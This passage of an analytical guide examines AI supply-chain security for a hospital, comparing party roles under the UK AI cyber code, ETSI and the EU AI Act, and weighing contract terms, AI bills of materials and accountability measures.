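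The hospital could use this matrix if it built a language model to draft discharge letters, but not to compare its suppliers. The three groups don't include data brokers or cloud hosts, and a single row covers all supply-chain weaknesses. Pankajakshan and colleagues also call for case studies with real organisations, because the university in their example is fictional, as is ANSSI's vaccine maker.

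Their matrix shows which threats concern end users, whereas ANSSI's formula measures only the danger that a party poses. But the impact ratings mostly cover damage to the organisation, such as fines and lost reputation. The matrix lists "user harm" as a consequence of several threats, but privacy is the only kind of user harm with its own rating.

The people who pose the least danger may have the most to lose. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions to be the most vulnerable groups, ahead of developers. The hospital's patients can't administer any systems, so ANSSI's formula would probably put them in the watch zone or out of scope. The hospital could rate how much each party would suffer if the model failed and keep that rating separate from the threat level, so that a high score on one doesn't hide a low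 score on the other.

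## What law, contracts and records can put in place of trust

A threat model describes what other parties could do to the hospital. Laws and contracts set out what those parties must do, and records help someone check later whether they did it. Before relying on any of these, the hospital has to work out which official role each party has, and the official texts divide the roles differently.

### Who counts as what

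The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary code with 13 principles. It defines five groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators put one to work in their own organisation, or do this for others under contract.
- Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity.
- End users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
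- Affected entities are people, and also other technologies, that the system affects although they may never use it.

For nearly every principle, the UK government names the groups that the principle mainly binds. Developers, for example, have to document their data and models, and system operators have to warn users before updating a model. One organisation can have several roles. A firm that sells models without developing or deploying them probably has no role, which would leave out resellers like those whose cheap version of Gemini did badly on medical exam questions.

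ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turned the code into a European standard with almost the same definitions.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, uses other terms, "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a draft standard meant to support the Act, repeats these definitions.

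Article 25 of the Act requires anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The maintainers of a free library such as LiteLLM would generally be exempt. A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25, for instance by substantially changing a high-risk system.

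| Party | UK code and ETSI standard | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | System operator and data custodian | Provider and deployer |
| Partner hospitals | Data custodians | No clear role |
| Broker | Probably a data custodian | No clear role |
| Contract developer | Developer | Supplier under Article 25 |
| Cloud host | None if it only rents out machines; system operator if it also deploys the model | Supplier under Article 25 |
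| Company whose language model drafts letters | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Nurses | End users | None, because they work under the hospital's authority |
| Patients | Affected entities, on the likely reading | None, but they have some rights |

The contract developer builds the readmission model, but the hospital network is its provider, because it commissioned the model and uses it under its own name. ETSI notes that developers "can be" providers. A team that took this to mean they always are could assign the hospital network's heaviest legal duties to the developer.

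Data owners have a role in the UK code but not in the AI Act, which is odd given how much damage bad data can do. Article 25 doesn't mention data, so lawyers could argue about whether a file of incomes is a "component" or whether selling one is a "service".

### People who never use the system

After a public consultation, the UK government added data custodians and affected entities to its list of groups. It defined affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. Taken literally, this includes almost everyone in the country but leaves out a patient who misses a follow-up call because of a wrong flag. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* interprets the phrase as "only indirectly affected", which is probably what the government meant. Even that reading is a poor fit for someone the model scores personally. ETSI kept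 the government's wording.

The code doesn't do much for this group. One provision recommends that developers and system operators support end users and affected entities during and after a security incident, but under a process agreed in contracts with the end users, and the patients have no such contract. Another provision requires system operators to explain to end users how "their data" will be used. At the hospital, the end users are nurses, but the data is mostly about patients. The UK government points out that data protection law covers some of this gap.

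The AI Act groups providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others as "operators". Affected people are not operators, but they have some rights, such as the right to ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, so the hospital's patients won't have it if the readmission model is high-risk only because it counts as a medical device.

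The hospital can add a row for patients to its list of roles without waiting for anyone to correct a definition. The row should list who will tell patients about a leak or a faulty model, and whom they can contact if they think the model has missed them. A patient who came back to hospital without getting a call may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

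The EU has postponed much of the AI Act. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Part of the Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force, with two new bans since 2 December |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | In force |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
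| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the new bans cover sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. These bans don't affect the hospital. The duties for general-purpose models apply to the company behind any language model that drafts the hospital's letters. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can now fine such companies.

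Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Article 25 is in Section 3, so the Act doesn't yet oblige any supplier to sign the agreement that article describes.

It isn't clear which date applies to the readmission model. National Law Review lists medical devices among the regulated products, so the 2028 date would apply if the model counts as a high-risk medical device. The 2027 date could apply if the hospital is a public body and the model helps decide who gets an essential service. A lawyer might also conclude that the model isn't high-risk.

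Some of the technical detail isn't ready either, because CEN-CENELEC doesn't plan to publish its standard until January 2027. The draft defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties", so a hospital that followed it perfectly would need to deal separately with partners who leave out records and nurses who misread flags.

For now, the hospital's main legal protection is data protection law, which requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf, such as the cloud host. For most other promises, the hospital will have to rely on what it can negotiate.

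### What to put in a contract

In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains with seven partner agencies. One was the US National Security Agency, and NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page dates the document 13 March. The New Zealand agency's copy, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, suggests several terms for contracts with suppliers:

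- limits on using the customer's data for training
- a right to audit the supplier
- requirements for keeping the service running
- a written division of security tasks, because unclear responsibilities can leave gaps

The agencies also advise customers to make sure that suppliers report security incidents once they discover them.

Terms like these assign duties and settle who pays if something goes wrong, but they don't reveal a breach. Suppose the broker saves 25,000 euros by guessing incomes instead of researching them, and its contract sets a 200,000 euro penalty for guessing.

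| Arrangement | Chance that the hospital finds out | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | 5% | 10,000 euros |
| Contract with double the penalty | 5% | 20,000 euros |
| Original contract, plus a survey of patients' real incomes | 50% | 100,000 euros |

Only the survey makes guessing not worth the risk for the broker. Doubling the penalty isn't enough, even though it is free and looks tough, and a small broker might go bankrupt before paying 400,000 euros. A right to audit isn't enough on its own either, because it has no effect until the hospital sends an auditor.

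A duty to report incidents depends on the supplier noticing them. Google took 19 months to recognise Ding's first uploads as theft, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would have started only then.

Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. In the matrix of who relies on whom, nine cells had a star because the two parties had no direct agreement. The partner hospitals can require the network to put their terms into its contract with the cloud host, so that the host at least owes a duty to the network. If the host breaks those terms, any compensation will probably go to the network, not to the patients whose records leaked.

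ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies in 18 other countries co-signed for the Paris AI summit, lists questions for organisations that plan to use AI. Three of them are especially useful to ask before signing a contract.

The first concerns the system's chain of dependencies. Answering it could reveal suppliers that the developer and the cloud host share.

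ANSSI also asks about suppliers' reputation and financial health. Reputation is weak evidence, since Mercor was working for some of the best-known AI companies when thieves got in. Financial health is easier to check, but ANSSI's scoring formula doesn't rate it separately. If the contract developer might go bankrupt, the hospital should get the firm's code and notes every month instead of at the end of the project.

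The third question is whether the contract has a "reversibility clause", meaning a right to take the data back and leave, and whether the time and connection available make that feasible. Suppose the hospital also keeps 40 terabytes of scans with its cloud host, and the contract gives it 30 days to move out. At 100 megabits per second, copying the scans would take 37 days. The clause would be legally sound, but the hospital couldn't copy all its scans in time, and nobody would find this out until it tried.

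ANSSI also recommends that organisations identify key individuals and supervise subcontractors. This is close to ENISA's idea of listing people, but more practical because it requires a name rather than just a category.

The NSA and its partners are less helpful when they advise customers to get data and models from "trusted and reputable" providers, because customers who can already tell which providers deserve trust have little need for that advice. They also admit that, for models, following it doesn't remove all the risk. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) has a better slogan, "Know Your Supplier", which at least requires customers to learn something about their suppliers.

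### The G7's list of components

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. These are 50 fields in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance.

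These are in addition to the usual software fields. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with partners in July, sets out the general minimum and replaces a US version from 2021.

Some of the hospital's entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the readmission model | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
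| Model producer | The contract developer's firm | Whether the person who understands the model still works there |
| Model hash | A code computed from the model file | Whether the model was sound when someone computed the code |
| Dataset provenance | Incomes bought from the broker under a commercial agreement | Where the broker got them |
| Dataset statistical properties | Average income of 34,000 euros | Whether the individual incomes are right |
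| Dataset sensitivity | Medical and personal data | Whether patients know about this use |
| Security controls | Encryption and access limits | Whether anyone has switched them off since |

The list's author signs it digitally but, as with a supplier's data file, a valid signature doesn't show that the entries are true. The author may be the company that produced the model or somebody else. If the contract developer writes the list, it is vouching for its own work. An outside author is more independent but may know less. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors who don't have the model file to enter its hash as "unknown".

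Many entries can be links to web pages. The signature covers the address but not the page, so a supplier could rewrite its description of the training data next year and the signature would still be valid. The hospital should save a copy of every linked page on the day it receives the list.

The list covers the hardware and the software on it, but has no field for the company that runs the computers, for users or for affected people. The working group considered recording how much a system decides for itself, but left this out. A list for the engineer's AI agent therefore wouldn't have to show whether the agent proposes deletions or carries them out.

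The list is most useful in an emergency. After the attack on LiteLLM, a company with an accurate SBOM could have searched it for the library's name and version instead of asking every programmer. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives faster responses to flaws and breaches as a main benefit. However, the malicious versions may have been available for only 40 minutes, so a company that updates its list once a month could have installed and replaced one between updates without it appearing on the list.

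The working group acknowledges that a list isn't enough by itself and has to be connected to other tools, such as programs that search for known flaws. The list is also voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that "minimum elements" can't serve as a minimum if nobody has to include them. They also find some fields too open-ended, such as "security controls", where one supplier could write a single word and another 40 pages. They would prefer a shorter list that companies can fill in consistently today. That seems right for a hospital, which would get more out of ten reliable entries than 50 vague ones.

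### Better security or just someone to blame?

Friedman and Leiserson expect openness about components to improve security through the market. If buyers can see where a model's data came from, suppliers have a reason to stop using badly sourced data. A sceptic would reply that suppliers will get better at filling in forms, and that the named party will take the blame when something goes wrong, while the system stays as weak as before.

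The UK code requires developers who find a threat they can't resolve to tell the system operators, who must then tell the end users. A hospital could meet this duty by telling a nurse that "the training data may have been poisoned", which is accurate but doesn't help the nurse decide what to do. A warning to ignore the system's flags for heart patients until Friday would be more useful, because the nurse could act on it. The UK government recommends including such advice but doesn't require it.

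The code handles human oversight better. Where a system's safety depends on people checking its outputs, developers or system operators have to provide technical measures that support the checking. This places the duty on those who can change the interface rather than on the people who use it, such as nurses.

There seems to be little direct evidence about who is right. Friedman and Leiserson cite a count of 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs, and the UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation supported its plan. These figures show that the idea is popular but don't show whether it prevents attacks.

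Clear responsibility gets problems fixed in some cases but not in others. Microsoft was clearly responsible for its exposed storage link and Google for its Vertex AI flaw, and both companies acted fairly quickly once outsiders reported the problems. But organisations failed to fully fix most of the critical flaws in Verizon's data, even though most of those organisations presumably had somebody in charge of updates. Intel and AMD were just as clear that physical attacks were not their responsibility, which left the risk with cloud customers, who can't guard the host's building.

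When another library is compromised, researchers could run a better test by comparing how long organisations with and without component lists take to find and remove it. They would have to account for careful organisations being more likely to keep lists.

For now, the cases suggest that naming a party helps when that party can fix the problem and somebody else would notice if it didn't. The hospital could therefore name one person to carry out each duty and another to check that it was done. For example, when the contract developer's engineer leaves, an administrator would close the engineer's account, and the project manager would check the list of open accounts at the end of the month.
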